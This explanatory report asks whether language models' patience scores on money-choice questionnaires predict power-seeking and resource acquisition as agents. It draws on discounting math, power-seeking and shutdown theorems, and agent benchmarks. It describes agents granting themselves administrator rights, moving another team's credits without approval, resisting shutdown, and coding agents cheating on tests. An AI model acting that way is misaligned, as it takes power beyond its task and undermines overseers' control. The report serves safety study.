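# Does a language model's measured patience predict how many resources it acquires as an agent?

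## Patience, power-seeking and how one could predict the other

In economics, patience is how much weight a person gives to later rewards. Economists measure it with intertemporal-choice tests, in which people choose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Researchers now give the same tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies also run these models as agents, which use tools and take many actions in a row to complete a task. Along the way, an agent may come across money, computing power or access rights that it could take.

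Suppose two models each answer 27 questions about whether to take a smaller sum of money now or a larger sum later. One nearly always waits for the larger sum, while the other often takes the smaller one. Each model then spends an afternoon administering a company's servers, where it could take control of an unspent budget and some loosely guarded permissions. Could someone who had seen only the answers about money reasonably expect the patient model to finish with more resources?

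A language model's measured patience might predict how many resources it acquires as an agent, because budgets and permissions are mostly useful later and a patient model seems to give later rewards more weight. One reason for doubt is that a language model cannot spend the money it is offered in tests of patience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange about a list of choices between a sooner payment, which shrinks from 20 cents to 13, and 20 cents in four weeks. When asked how it had arrived at its answers, the model wrote that it did not have "a use for money" and had used what it knew about human impatience to estimate when to switch to the later payment.

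### From a money question to a discount rate

Anyone who compares rewards at different delays needs a rule for discounting the later one. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this rule, in which an option's value is its reward times a weight that depends on the delay, and the agent picks the option with the higher value. Two versions of the weight are in common use.

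Exponential discounting applies the same factor for every unit of time that passes:

value = γ^t × reward

Here t is the delay and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A γ near 1 means patience. Hyperbolic discounting divides instead:

value = reward / (1 + kt)

Here k is the discount rate, and a low k means patience. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting by the rate at which value falls at each moment. This rate is constant under exponential discounting but declines with longer delays under hyperbolic discounting.

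Researchers calculate k from the indifference point, where a person finds the two options equally good. If S dollars now are worth as much as L dollars after t days, then S = L / (1 + kt), so k = (L/S − 1) / t. The usual instrument is the 27-item Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire. Ozer and Nti (2026) quote two of its items in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. Indifference between 54 dollars today and 55 dollars in 117 days implies a k of about 0.00016 per day, and indifference between 11 dollars today and 30 dollars in seven days implies about 0.25. A single answer shows only whether k is above or below the k at which that item's options are equal, so the scorer looks for the k that agrees with the most answers. The two values above are also the ends of the scale. A model that waits on every item scores 0.00016 however patient it is, so the test cannot rank very patient models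 against each other.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues obtained a discount rate of 0.0016 per day for both a Claude model and a Gemini model, and they use 0.013 per day as the human benchmark. What is 100 dollars in a year worth today at each rate?

- With k = 0.0016, the divisor is 1 + 0.0016 × 365 = 1.584, and the 100 dollars are worth about 63.
- With k = 0.013, the divisor is 1 + 0.013 × 365 = 5.745, and they are worth about 17.

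An agent with the lower rate would turn down an immediate 60 dollars and wait, while an agent with the higher rate would take an immediate 20 dollars rather than wait.

The choice of formula also matters, because preferences can reverse over time under hyperbolic discounting but not under exponential discounting. With k = 0.013 again, a hyperbolic agent values 100 dollars in 100 days at about 43 dollars today, so it takes 50 dollars today instead. If we push both payments back by a year, their values become about 9 and 14 dollars, and the agent prefers to wait for the 100. When the year is up, it will switch back to the 50. Such an agent can plan to save and then spend, which makes its savings harder to forecast from k alone.

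A measured k also reflects things other than how much somebody cares about the future. Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to several sources, including impatience and the risk that the later reward never arrives, and they show that slow growth in a reward looks the same to an observer as steep discounting. The economics paper *Myopia and Discounting* considers agents who are perfectly patient but forecast badly. Such an agent estimates the value of a future event by simulating it, knows that the simulation is noisy, and so pulls the estimate towards its prior expectation. If the noise grows in proportion to the delay, the agent behaves as if it discounted by 1 / (1 + at), the same hyperbola as above with a in place of k. Two models that give the future equal weight could therefore get different scores because one forecasts better.

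### Resources, power and permission

Here, resource acquisition means gaining money, compute, permissions or influence that the agent can use later, whether or not anyone allows it. Power-seeking is narrower and means acquiring resources or control beyond what the assigned task needs. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) uses a similar definition that also covers evading oversight and resisting shutdown. It measures power-seeking by fixing the minimum that a task requires and then checking what the agent took beyond that. In one example, the agent has to create an account called "auditor" that can only read log files. If the agent also grants itself passwordless administrator rights along the way, that counts as power-seeking.

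Whether an agent needs a resource is separate from whether it is allowed to take it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives an agent the task of keeping a cloud service running when its budget is short. The agent can ask for an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the finance approval that the rules require. Some versions of the task allow this shortcut. The agent takes the same action and gains the same credits in each version, but the transfer is recorded as a violation only when the rules forbid it.

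In a game that rewards wealth, a model that saves and invests is playing well, which is no cause for concern. Forbidden acquisition also requires a willingness to break rules, which questions about taking money now or later don't measure. Measured patience might well correlate with permitted acquisition and be unrelated to forbidden acquisition. A study that added the two together would hide this difference.

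Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice, and capability is what it is able to do. An agent that ends a task with no extra permissions may have left them alone or may never have found them. Azarm and colleagues therefore exclude task success from their power-seeking scores, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues record task success separately from use of the shortcut. A total on its own, such as the money a model holds at the end of a text game, mixes propensity with capability.

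### What it would mean for a test to predict

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts behaviour outside the test. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The correlations are modest even for people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) cite human benchmarks of about .47 between stating an intention to do a specific thing and doing it, and rarely more than .20 between a broad personality trait and a specific act. Squared, those correlations correspond to 22% and 4% of the variation in behaviour. Using a money questionnaire to predict whether a model takes permissions on a server is probably closer to the broad-trait case. Tannira and Bettencourt describe measured discount rates as only "weakly predictive of behavior outside the laboratory" in people, for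 whom the tests were designed.

A reliable score is not necessarily valid. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would reappear if the measurement were repeated. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about typical chatbot habits, put each of them to 25 models 30 times, and got highly reliable scales. On average, the scales correlated at .09 with human ratings of the same models' behavior. Models that described themselves as wordy hardly wrote more words than the others (r = .12).

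Contreras's result may not transfer to intertemporal-choice tests, in which the model chooses between options instead of describing itself. Still, both are elicitation methods, which infer preferences from answers to isolated questions rather than from action in an environment. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an alternative by Cook and colleagues that recovers a model's effective discounting from a sequential job search. A rate obtained that way might predict an agent's conduct better than the questionnaire does, because the measurement already involves a series of connected decisions.

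### Three claims inside one sentence

"Patient models acquire more" can mean at least three things, and support for one reading is not support for the others.

If the sentence is read as a comparison between models, it is a forecast that those with a lower k will tend to finish with more resources. Patience need not be the cause for this forecast to hold. The forecast would be enough for somebody who wants a cheap screening test before putting an agent to work.

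For a single model, the causal version of the prediction is that making the model more patient, with everything else unchanged, will make it acquire more resources. Researchers can try to change a model's patience with a steering vector, a direction they add to its internal activations to shift its behaviour. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* describes using one to shift the time preferences of Qwen3-32B, a language model, in both directions. Testing the prediction would also require measuring whether the model's resource acquisition changes with its time preferences. A result from one model would not settle the question for others. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the settings of individual models and correlated their stated dispositions with their behaviour in four tasks. The overall correlation was +.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude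 3.7 Sonnet.

The sentence can also be read as a claim about training, that whatever makes models patient also makes them acquisitive. In a post that Murphy co-wrote before the tests existed, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, the authors expected fine-tuning on human feedback to make language models less myopic, because it trains them on whole completions rather than just the next token (a word or piece of a word). They thought a longer horizon was probably a precondition for deceptive behaviour. But training on long tasks could teach waiting and stockpiling as two unrelated habits. The claim about training would then be true, but the causal claim about a single model would be false, because steering the model to be less patient would not stop it from stockpiling.

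### Three views of the likely answer

On the patience-driven view, resources give an agent more options later, so an agent that puts more weight on the future will gather more resources. Models with a low k on the money test would then gather more when they act as agents.

On the no-carry-over view, a language model's answers to isolated questions and its actions in an environment have largely separate causes. If so, its k could be perfectly repeatable and still be no help in predicting what it does with a budget.

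On the capability view, stronger models work out the value of waiting more accurately and also find more of the resources within reach, partly because they have greater planning depth. Planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent works out the consequences of an action, regardless of how much weight it gives them. Patience and resource acquisition would then be correlated across models, but the correlation would shrink or vanish among models of equal ability.

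These views come from separate literatures that seldom refer to each other. They were not developed as rival answers to this question, and each must be extended a little to apply to it.

The view that patience drives power-seeking comes from mathematical work on idealised agents. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that the discount factor, γ, affects which action counts as power-seeking. Power here is roughly how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. When γ is 0, and under some simplifying assumptions, the most power-seeking action leads to the position with the most immediate next steps. When γ is 1, staying put is as power-seeking as any other action. These results don't show that patient agents acquire more resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to the best-known argument in this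 line of work, by Turner and colleagues, partly on the ground that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave.

The view that measured preferences don't carry over into behaviour comes from psychological testing of language models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) elicited consistent preferences from seven models, then offered them preferred or dispreferred outcomes as a prize for good writing. Judges favoured the work done for the preferred prize 51.2% of the time, close to chance. Work done after a plain request for more effort won 76.8% of the time. The experiment measured writing quality rather than resource acquisition, and none of the prizes concerned money now or later.

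*Utility Engineering* (2025) is the nearest source for the capability view and covers both discounting and attitudes to power. A hyperbolic curve fitted the discounting of larger models better, and models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, tended to be more averse to coercive power. Preference for non-coercive power showed no trend, which fits the capability view less well. The study measures preferences over described outcomes, not actions, and does not correlate the discounting results with the power results.

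As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a correlation between measured patience and resource acquisition in language models. The closest study is by Ozer and Nti, who gave seven models the Kirby questionnaire and then ran the same models as coding agents on tasks that no honest solution could pass. All seven looked patient in the plain version of the questionnaire, but their cheating rates ranged from 0 to 100%. Ozer and Nti do not report how the discount rate k relates to cheating, and with seven models a correlation would have to exceed about .75 to be significant at the usual threshold. Cheating on a coding test also differs from acquiring resources.

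## The case that patient agents gather more resources

Nobody has published the correlation, so the case for expecting it rests on theory and studies of people. In theory, an agent must give something up now to get most resources, and the benefit comes later. For example, requesting access to a database takes time, and the access speeds up only the work that follows. The discount factor, γ, determines how much that later work counts.

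### Acquisition as an investment

Suppose an agent earns 10 points per step. It can give up one step's earnings to get a permission that adds 1 point to every later step. If the run never ends, the permission is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

The purchase is worthwhile if this value exceeds 10 points, so γ has to be above 10/11, or about 0.91. Suppose two agents have the same goal and the same abilities but differ in patience. The more patient agent, with γ = 0.95, values the permission at 19 points and buys it, while the other, with γ = 0.90, values it at 9 points and carries on working without it.

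Most runs do end, however. With n steps left after the purchase, the permission is worth γ(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ). Five later steps can add at most 5 points, so with five steps left the purchase never pays, even at γ = 1. For longer runs, the answer depends on both numbers:

| γ | Fewest later steps for the permission to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 15 |
| 0.92 | 25 |
| 0.90 | never |

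Agents with γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 act differently only when 11 to 14 steps remain after the purchase. Neither agent buys in shorter runs, and both buy in longer ones. Researchers who want to detect differences in patience from behaviour therefore have to choose the episode length carefully.

The cut-off at 0.91 also depends on exponential discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, the permission is worth 1/(1 + k) + 1/(1 + 2k) + …, and this sum grows without limit, so a hyperbolic agent with any k will buy the permission if the run is long enough. With k = 1 per step, a reward loses half its value after one step, and the agent buys the permission only if at least about 33,600 steps remain. An exponential agent that also halves a reward's value after one step (γ = 0.5) never buys the permission, because it values it at 1 point.

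### Power as average attainable value

In the permission example we know what the agent wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask which positions would be useful to an agent whose goal we don't know. Their agent moves between states and earns a reward in each. To measure the power of a state, they draw a reward function at random and work out the highest discounted total that the agent could earn from there. They leave out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the rest so that it doesn't grow merely because γ does. The average over all the reward functions is the state's power:

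power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best attainable discounted total and R(s) is the reward for being in state s now.

Three small cases show how γ enters. Let every state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1.

- In a dead end, the agent can only stay where it is and collect that state's reward for ever. The power is 1/2, the average of one draw, at every γ.
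- If the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and remain there, it gets the better of two draws. The power is 2/3, again at every γ.
- If the agent can visit the neighbouring state but must come straight back, the power is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ). This falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to about 0.58 at γ = 1.

The last case shows that the future is not always worth more to a patient agent. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the better state, but a patient agent must also count the return trips, because it can occupy the neighbouring state only every other step.

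A theorem by Turner and colleagues gives the patience-driven view some support. Suppose a fork has a right branch that contains a copy of everything on the left branch plus some extra options. At γ = 0, if all rewards come from the same distribution, the two branches are equally likely to be the best choice, because the agent compares only the next two states. When γ is strictly between 0 and 1, going right is optimal for more reward functions than going left. The tendency to keep options open therefore appears once an agent gives the future some weight. But the theorem doesn't show that this tendency gets stronger as γ rises from, say, 0.5 to 0.99, which a correlation between patience and acquisition would require.

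Turner and colleagues' results for γ = 1 apply to many more environments. An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless run tends to head for the part of the environment with more places to settle, and so tends to avoid being switched off. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This conjecture is closer than any of their theorems to the claim that patient agents gather more resources.

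In these results, "most" means that, for any reward function, at least half of the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour the branch with more options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises that share to at least three-quarters in a small example, again for agents that maximise average reward. The increase comes from the number of options in the environment, with patience held fixed. Two models in the same sandbox face the same options, so this result gives no reason to expect a difference between them.

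### Paying to control an off switch

An agent that can decide whether people switch it off has influence it can use later, which this report counts as a resource. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents with a shutdown button, and the third links an agent's patience to how much it will give up for this kind of influence.

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. Suppose also that its operators will shut it down at the second step unless it spends the whole first step preventing this. It can either work normally and discover 50 facts before the shutdown, or prevent the shutdown and discover none at the first step and 101 at the second. If the agent is indifferent between stopping after 50 facts and running for one more unproductive step before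 stopping, its preference for the 101 facts commits it to preventing the shutdown. With exponential discounting, it would give up as many as 101γ facts at the first step, where γ is its discount factor. That is about 50 facts at γ = 0.5 and about 91 at γ = 0.9.

The general theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two courses of events, and that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer. The agent must also be indifferent between two courses of events that give it the same utility at every step and the same moment of shutdown. Finally, it must be patient in the case at hand, meaning that it accepts less now for more later. Under these conditions, the agent will sacrifice something early to prevent a later shutdown if it expects further operation to be better than stopping, or to bring one about if it expects further operation to be worse. A patient agent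 will sacrifice more in both cases, so Thornley concludes that patience trades off against the ability to shut an agent down.

On the question of resources, this result is stronger than the ones about power, because it shows that the amount an agent would give up to disable its button rises with patience, not just that the amount is above zero. But the result only concerns what an agent would be willing to give up. An agent needs very little patience to disable the button if it gives up nothing by doing so, and no amount of patience will lead it to disable a button it can't reach.

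Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether results like these describe agents that people have asked to stop. He is responding to Thornley's first theorem, which says that an agent acts on its preference between being shut down and carrying on. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. When a person asks the agent to stop, the request is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has another reason to comply. The same reply works against the third theorem. If obeying the request is among the agent's goals, the steps after a refused shutdown may be worth less to it than stopping, in which case patience gives it no reason to sacrifice anything to reach them.

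Thorstad also discusses simple agents deliberately trained to be patient without generally seeking more time to gather resources. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in a small grid, where reaching a button makes the game longer. An ordinary agent goes for the button when the extra time lets it collect more coins. The trained agents have preferences only between games of the same length, so they choose at random between the short game and the long one. Within a game of any given length they plan well, and will pass up a near coin for a better one further on. Thorstad considers the random choice a drawback, since there is no limit to how many coins the agents could miss. Their behavior also shows that an agent can be patient in every choice between rewards within a fixed period and still have no general tendency to extend the period.

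A theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, as Thorstad reconstructs it, requires the agent to be patient. Suppose that under some goal, shutting down is the best choice in an unfamiliar situation. If we swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, and γ is high enough, shutting down is no longer the best choice. To conclude that real agents will probably avoid shutdown, we would also have to assume that training is equally likely to produce every goal that fits the training data. Thorstad finds this implausible because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across an albino snake. The theorem also doesn't show which of two agents would resist shutdown more if both are patient enough for it to apply.

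An agent also won't necessarily pursue everything that would help it reach its goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad points out that although money would help with many of his goals, he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Patience makes the money worth more to him, but it doesn't weaken those values. The theoretical argument therefore fits permitted acquisition better than forbidden acquisition.

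### When more patience makes no difference

An example in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, complicates the prediction further. An agent can go down, to a state with more options for its next step, or up, to one with better long-run prospects. Going down counts as seeking more power when γ is near 0, but going up does when γ is near 1. Turner suggests that impatient agents might tend to accumulate short-term power and patient ones long-term power. In a sandbox, short-term power might be spare credits that an agent can use in the next minute, and long-term power might be an administrator account that is useful for weeks. A researcher who counted only the credits could find that the impatient model had acquired more.

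The same thesis proves that once the discount factor γ is high enough, the ranking of states by power stops changing. The threshold depends on the environment, but above it, the ranking is the same for two agents with different discount factors. If current models are all very patient, as the seven in Ozer and Nti's study appeared to be on the plain questionnaire, the theory may predict no difference between them.

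An agent doesn't always do best by taking the more powerful position. Turner and colleagues give an example at γ = 1 with one route to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. With randomly drawn rewards, the route to the more powerful state is the better choice only a third of the time. Power is an average, so a state can have high power because it is excellent for a few goals, even if it is the worse choice for most. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* also describes an agent that moves to the most powerful state available and then, one step later, to the least powerful, which the thesis compares to earning money in order to spend it. A patient agent might well hold the most resources halfway through a task and have none left at the end, when many tests would count them.

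An agent doesn't need patience to acquire a resource that benefits it immediately. If taking the permission in the first example had no downside and added a point to the current step, an agent with γ = 0 would take it too. In some cases, impatience could even lead to more acquisition. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' cloud-service task, asking for a bigger budget may mean waiting, while moving another team's credits works immediately. All else equal, an agent that cares mostly about the next few minutes has more reason to move the credits. Patience and forbidden acquisition might therefore be negatively correlated in such tasks.

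### A daily rate and an hour-long task

The most serious problem for the patience-driven view is that questionnaires measure k per day, with delays of weeks or months, while an agent may finish its task within an hour. The rates from Rios-Sialer and colleagues are 0.0016 per day for the models and 0.013 for people. At the models' rate, 100 dollars due in an hour loses less than one cent in value, and at the human rate it loses about five cents. Two agents whose questionnaire rates differ by a factor of eight should therefore value a reward at the end of the hour almost exactly as much as the same reward now.

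In the permission example, suppose each step takes a minute and the agent can buy the permission in the first minute of an hour, leaving 59 later steps. The permission is worth 59.0 points with k = 0.0016 per day, and 58.7 with k = 0.25 per day, the impatient end of the Kirby questionnaire's scale. The price is 10 points, so every agent that the questionnaire can score should buy it. Discounting would put an agent off only if k were about 390 per day, more than a thousand times the top of the scale. If agents in an hour-long sandbox acquire different amounts, something other than their discount rate per day must be responsible, possibly greater capability.

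A defender of the patience-driven view could reply that models discount by something other than clock time. A model might discount by the step, so that a reward 50 actions away counts as distant however quickly the actions go by. Or, if the sandbox simulates a business over several months, the model might treat those months as real. Both are possible, but then the relevant quantity is a discount rate per step or per simulated month, and a questionnaire about dollars and days doesn't directly measure the rate per step.

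An agent's patience also depends on how long it expects its future to last. *Future Time Perspective Impacts Gain-Related but Not Loss-Related Intertemporal Choice* reports that human participants had a mean discount rate (k) for gains of 0.15 when they thought of their future as limited and 0.08 when they thought of it as open-ended. The difference for losses was not significant. If models respond similarly, a model could appear patient when asked about next year's payment and act impatiently in a run it expects to end after 20 steps.

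How long a researcher observes an agent can matter as much. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a simulated agent that chooses between a small instant reward and a delayed one. In one run, the agent's discount function gave distant rewards more relative weight as time went on. For about 100 steps the agent took only the instant reward, and anyone who had stopped watching then would have called it short-sighted. It then alternated between the two rewards for a while and finally settled on the delayed one. Its discount function stayed the same throughout, and the experimenters detected no inconsistent choices.

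### Patience and wealth in people

Small differences in discounting can matter a great deal over a lifetime, even if they rarely matter over an hour. The best evidence that a patience test can predict how much someone accumulates comes from *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020). Epper, Fehr and colleagues tested 3,620 people in Denmark aged about 37 and linked their answers to the wealth records that banks and other institutions send to the tax authorities.

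Each participant received ten blocks of 100 points, each worth 25 Danish kroner (about 4 US dollars). They chose how many blocks to take in 8 weeks and left the rest until 16 weeks, when each would have grown by between 5% and 25%. A person's patience score is the average share of blocks they deferred over five such choices. A spin of a wheel selected one decision from the whole experiment, and the researchers paid it out by bank transfer on the promised date.

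From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third of the sample ranked on average 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution than the least patient third. In middle age the gap was 215,000 kroner (about 33,000 dollars), roughly half the median person's wealth. Patience predicted wealth about as well as education and about half as well as parents' wealth.

The average person in the most patient third ranks about 67 percentiles higher in patience than the average person in the least patient third. If the relationship is roughly linear, a difference of 6 to 7 wealth percentiles between these groups implies a rank correlation of only about 0.1, so patience would account for about 1% of the variation in wealth rank. A correlation of this size is easy to detect among 3,620 people but would be hard to distinguish from noise among a few dozen language models.

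Epper and colleagues then added 70 control variables to try to rule out other explanations, including education, income over time, school grades, starting wealth, parents' wealth and attitudes to risk. About three-quarters of the association remained. School grades are the closest of these controls to a measure of ability, so ability doesn't seem to explain most of the link in people.

The researchers also considered whether wealth might instead make people patient. They used an older survey of 2,548 people born between 1952 and 1955, who had answered a cruder question about patience when they were 18 to 21. Those who gave more patient answers still tended to be wealthier some 30 to 40 years later. This makes it unlikely that the link only reflects people's finances at the time of the test, although growing up in a rich family could explain both their patience at 18 and their wealth at 50.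 The article therefore says that its results "suggest" a role for saving, and notes that nobody can assign preferences to people at random. The University of Copenhagen's summary of the same research, *Patient people are wealthier* (2019), goes further and says that the research establishes a causal relationship.

Patience had only a small and statistically insignificant relation to wealth among people with few liquid assets relative to their income, who would probably struggle to borrow. These people can't run their wealth down any further, so the less patient among them end up with about as much as the more patient. Patience can predict accumulation only when people can choose how much to accumulate. Agents in a sandbox with a single spare permission are similarly constrained, so even large differences in their patience could produce only small differences in what they acquire.

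Other studies of people have mostly found similar results. Epper and colleagues cite Chabris and colleagues (2008) and several others as earlier evidence that discount rates from experiments predict real-life outcomes. *Time preferences and their life outcome correlates* (2020) reports on a representative survey of Hungarian adults, who answered questions about hypothetical payments. More patient people tended to have more education, higher income and wealth, better financial decisions and better health, but the pattern did not hold for unemployment. Language models also answer questions about imaginary money, and the survey suggests that such questions can predict some outcomes in people. However, people know what it is like to wait for money, and models may not.

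Tests that more closely resemble acquisition give less support to this case. Most estimates of discount rates come from experiments rather than from what people do with their own money. *Discount rate heterogeneity among older households* notes that 34 of the 42 studies in one well-known review were experimental. In animals, researchers can compare the two kinds of task directly. *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* describes four monkeys that first chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. They then foraged in patches that gave less and less, and had to decide when to leave for a fresh one. Leaving meant a longer wait for the next reward, so an impatient animal should have stayed. All four left much earlier than their discount rates predicted. Leaving a patch is the same kind of investment as buying the permission, and the choice test underestimated the monkeys'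 willingness to make it.

### Would the human result carry over to models?

The Danish study partly answers the problem of units. It tested delays of only 8 and 16 weeks, yet the scores predicted differences in wealth over 15 years. The average estimated discount rates, 39% to 51% a year, were far too high to take literally as a guide to saving. People's patience relative to others still predicted their wealth, so a patience test can rank people usefully even if its scale is wrong. A model's k might be informative in the same way, even if the number itself has no meaning in an hour-long task.

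However, the Danish study extrapolates from weeks to decades, while the sandbox requires extrapolating from longer periods to an hour. A slightly higher rate of saving compounds into a visible gap in wealth over decades, but an hour is too short for small differences to build up, and the calculations above suggest that they almost vanish.

In the savings model that Epper and colleagues use, people divide their lifetime income between spending now and spending later. Patient people spend less when they are young and more when they are old, so they are richer in the meantime. Patience matters here because people enjoy spending and find it hard to put off. A language model working as an agent doesn't normally spend its budget on itself, so it doesn't face that temptation. It may leave money unspent because the task doesn't call for spending, which would look like saving but have nothing to do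 with patience.

People also keep what they save, whereas an agent's credits and permissions usually belong to the company that runs it and, in a sandbox, normally disappear when the run ends. A patient model has no reason to collect resources that will be gone in an hour, unless they help with the present task or it predicts that they will last. The comparison with people is therefore most relevant to agents that run for months and keep their accounts, savings and access from one task to the next.

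## The case that stated preferences do not carry over into action

On the no-carry-over view, whatever makes a model patient on a questionnaire probably isn't at work when it runs a server, contrary to what the theoretical argument assumes. A model that picks $55 in 117 days over $54 today may be continuing a familiar kind of text, such as a psychology test or a page of financial advice. It could weigh the future differently when it decides whether to request access to a database. The evidence for this view comes from studies that measured other preferences with isolated questions and then looked for them in a different task.

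### Preferred prizes and better work

The clearest negative result comes from an experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, in which models did not write better when offered prizes they preferred. The researchers measured each model's preferences by having it choose repeatedly between two outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving some number of another animal, and fitting a ranking to its choices. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them.

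The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the resulting pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Entries written for the preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for them.

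The plain request for more effort led to reliably better work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and models told that they were "world-class" beat models told that they were "skilled" 61.2% of the time. These results suggest that the models weren't already doing their best and that the judges could recognise better work. The models also responded to some prizes. When the prize was a harmful cause, their work won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no named prize. But they didn't respond according to their own rankings, and a bigger gap between the two outcomes in the ranking made no difference.

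Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested several kinds of behaviour and got a more mixed result. They had five models rank 72 possible recipients of donations, and asked in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should give to. The advice closely matched the rankings (correlations of .94 to .98). The models also refused more often to advise about recipients they had ranked low (.57 to .83).

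The link weakened when Slama and colleagues gave the models tasks. They told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no reliable pattern. Even in the model with the strongest effect, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. On tasks that required tools, including hacking challenges, the researchers found no effect in any model. But they used only ten recipients for these tasks, with five runs for each combination of task and recipient, so they could have missed a small effect.

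The high correlations for advice are not very surprising, because asking a model which option it prefers is nearly the same as asking it which one the user should donate to. A question about dollars and a decision about server permissions have much less in common.

### A model of choice that separates discounting from planning

Writing quality is only indirect evidence of a preference. It would be better to infer preferences from an agent's decisions and compare them with its stated answers. This is difficult because an agent may pass up a later benefit because it doesn't value it much, didn't foresee it, or was repeating its last move. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, presents a model of choice with a separate parameter for each explanation.

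The model starts with a utility function, which scores an outcome by the agent's own money, its partner's money, the gap between the two and the effect on the environment. The weights on these four things are the agent's preferences. Next, the model gives each available action a value:

value of an action = immediate change in utility + γ × value of the best play afterwards

As before, γ is the discount factor. At γ = 1 the agent gives weight only to how the game ends, and at γ = 0 only to the current move.

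Planning has its own parameter, ω, the probability that the agent looks only one step ahead on a given decision. When it does, it leaves out the second term, however patient it is. Otherwise, it plans through all the remaining rounds.

The last stage turns values into choices. Actions with higher values are more likely, and a precision parameter determines how much more likely. Another parameter makes the agent more or less inclined to repeat its previous action. Finally, on a small share of decisions, ε, the agent picks at random. Altogether:

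P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(action if planning ahead) + ω × P(action if looking one step ahead)] + ε / number of actions

Abels and colleagues then look for the parameter values that make an agent's observed choices most probable, starting from a weak assumption that the agent is patient and plans ahead.

γ and ω need to be separate because discounting future points and failing to look ahead affect an agent's choices differently. Suppose an agent can give up 2 points now to gain 3 in the next round, and it reliably takes the action it values more. An agent with γ = 0.5 that always plans ahead values this investment at −2 + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so it never invests. An agent with γ = 1 and ω = 0.5 values later points as much as immediate ones but looks ahead only half the time, so it invests half the time. If the later gain rises to 5 points, the first agent values the investment at +0.5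 and always invests, while the second still invests half the time. Varying the later gain therefore reveals which kind of short-sightedness an agent has.

The second agent would look perfectly patient on the Kirby questionnaire, because every question states the later payment and its date, so the agent has nothing to work out. In a sandbox, it would still miss half its chances to invest. Even if patience is real and stable and the questionnaire measures it correctly, the score might be a poor predictor of how much an agent acquires.

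Preferences and decision-making are harder to separate in practice than in the example. The games in the study last at most five rounds, and different combinations of parameters can explain the same choices. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting all the parameters jointly does not guarantee a unique split between the two.

### Generous answers, self-interested play

Abels and colleagues applied this model to three open-weight language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The language models played three games against a scripted partner whose rule was stated in the prompt. In the first, a player can contribute tokens to a common fund, which leaves that player with less but raises the pair's total. In the second, both players risk losing part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold. In the third, they draw on a shared stock that collapses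 if they take too much.

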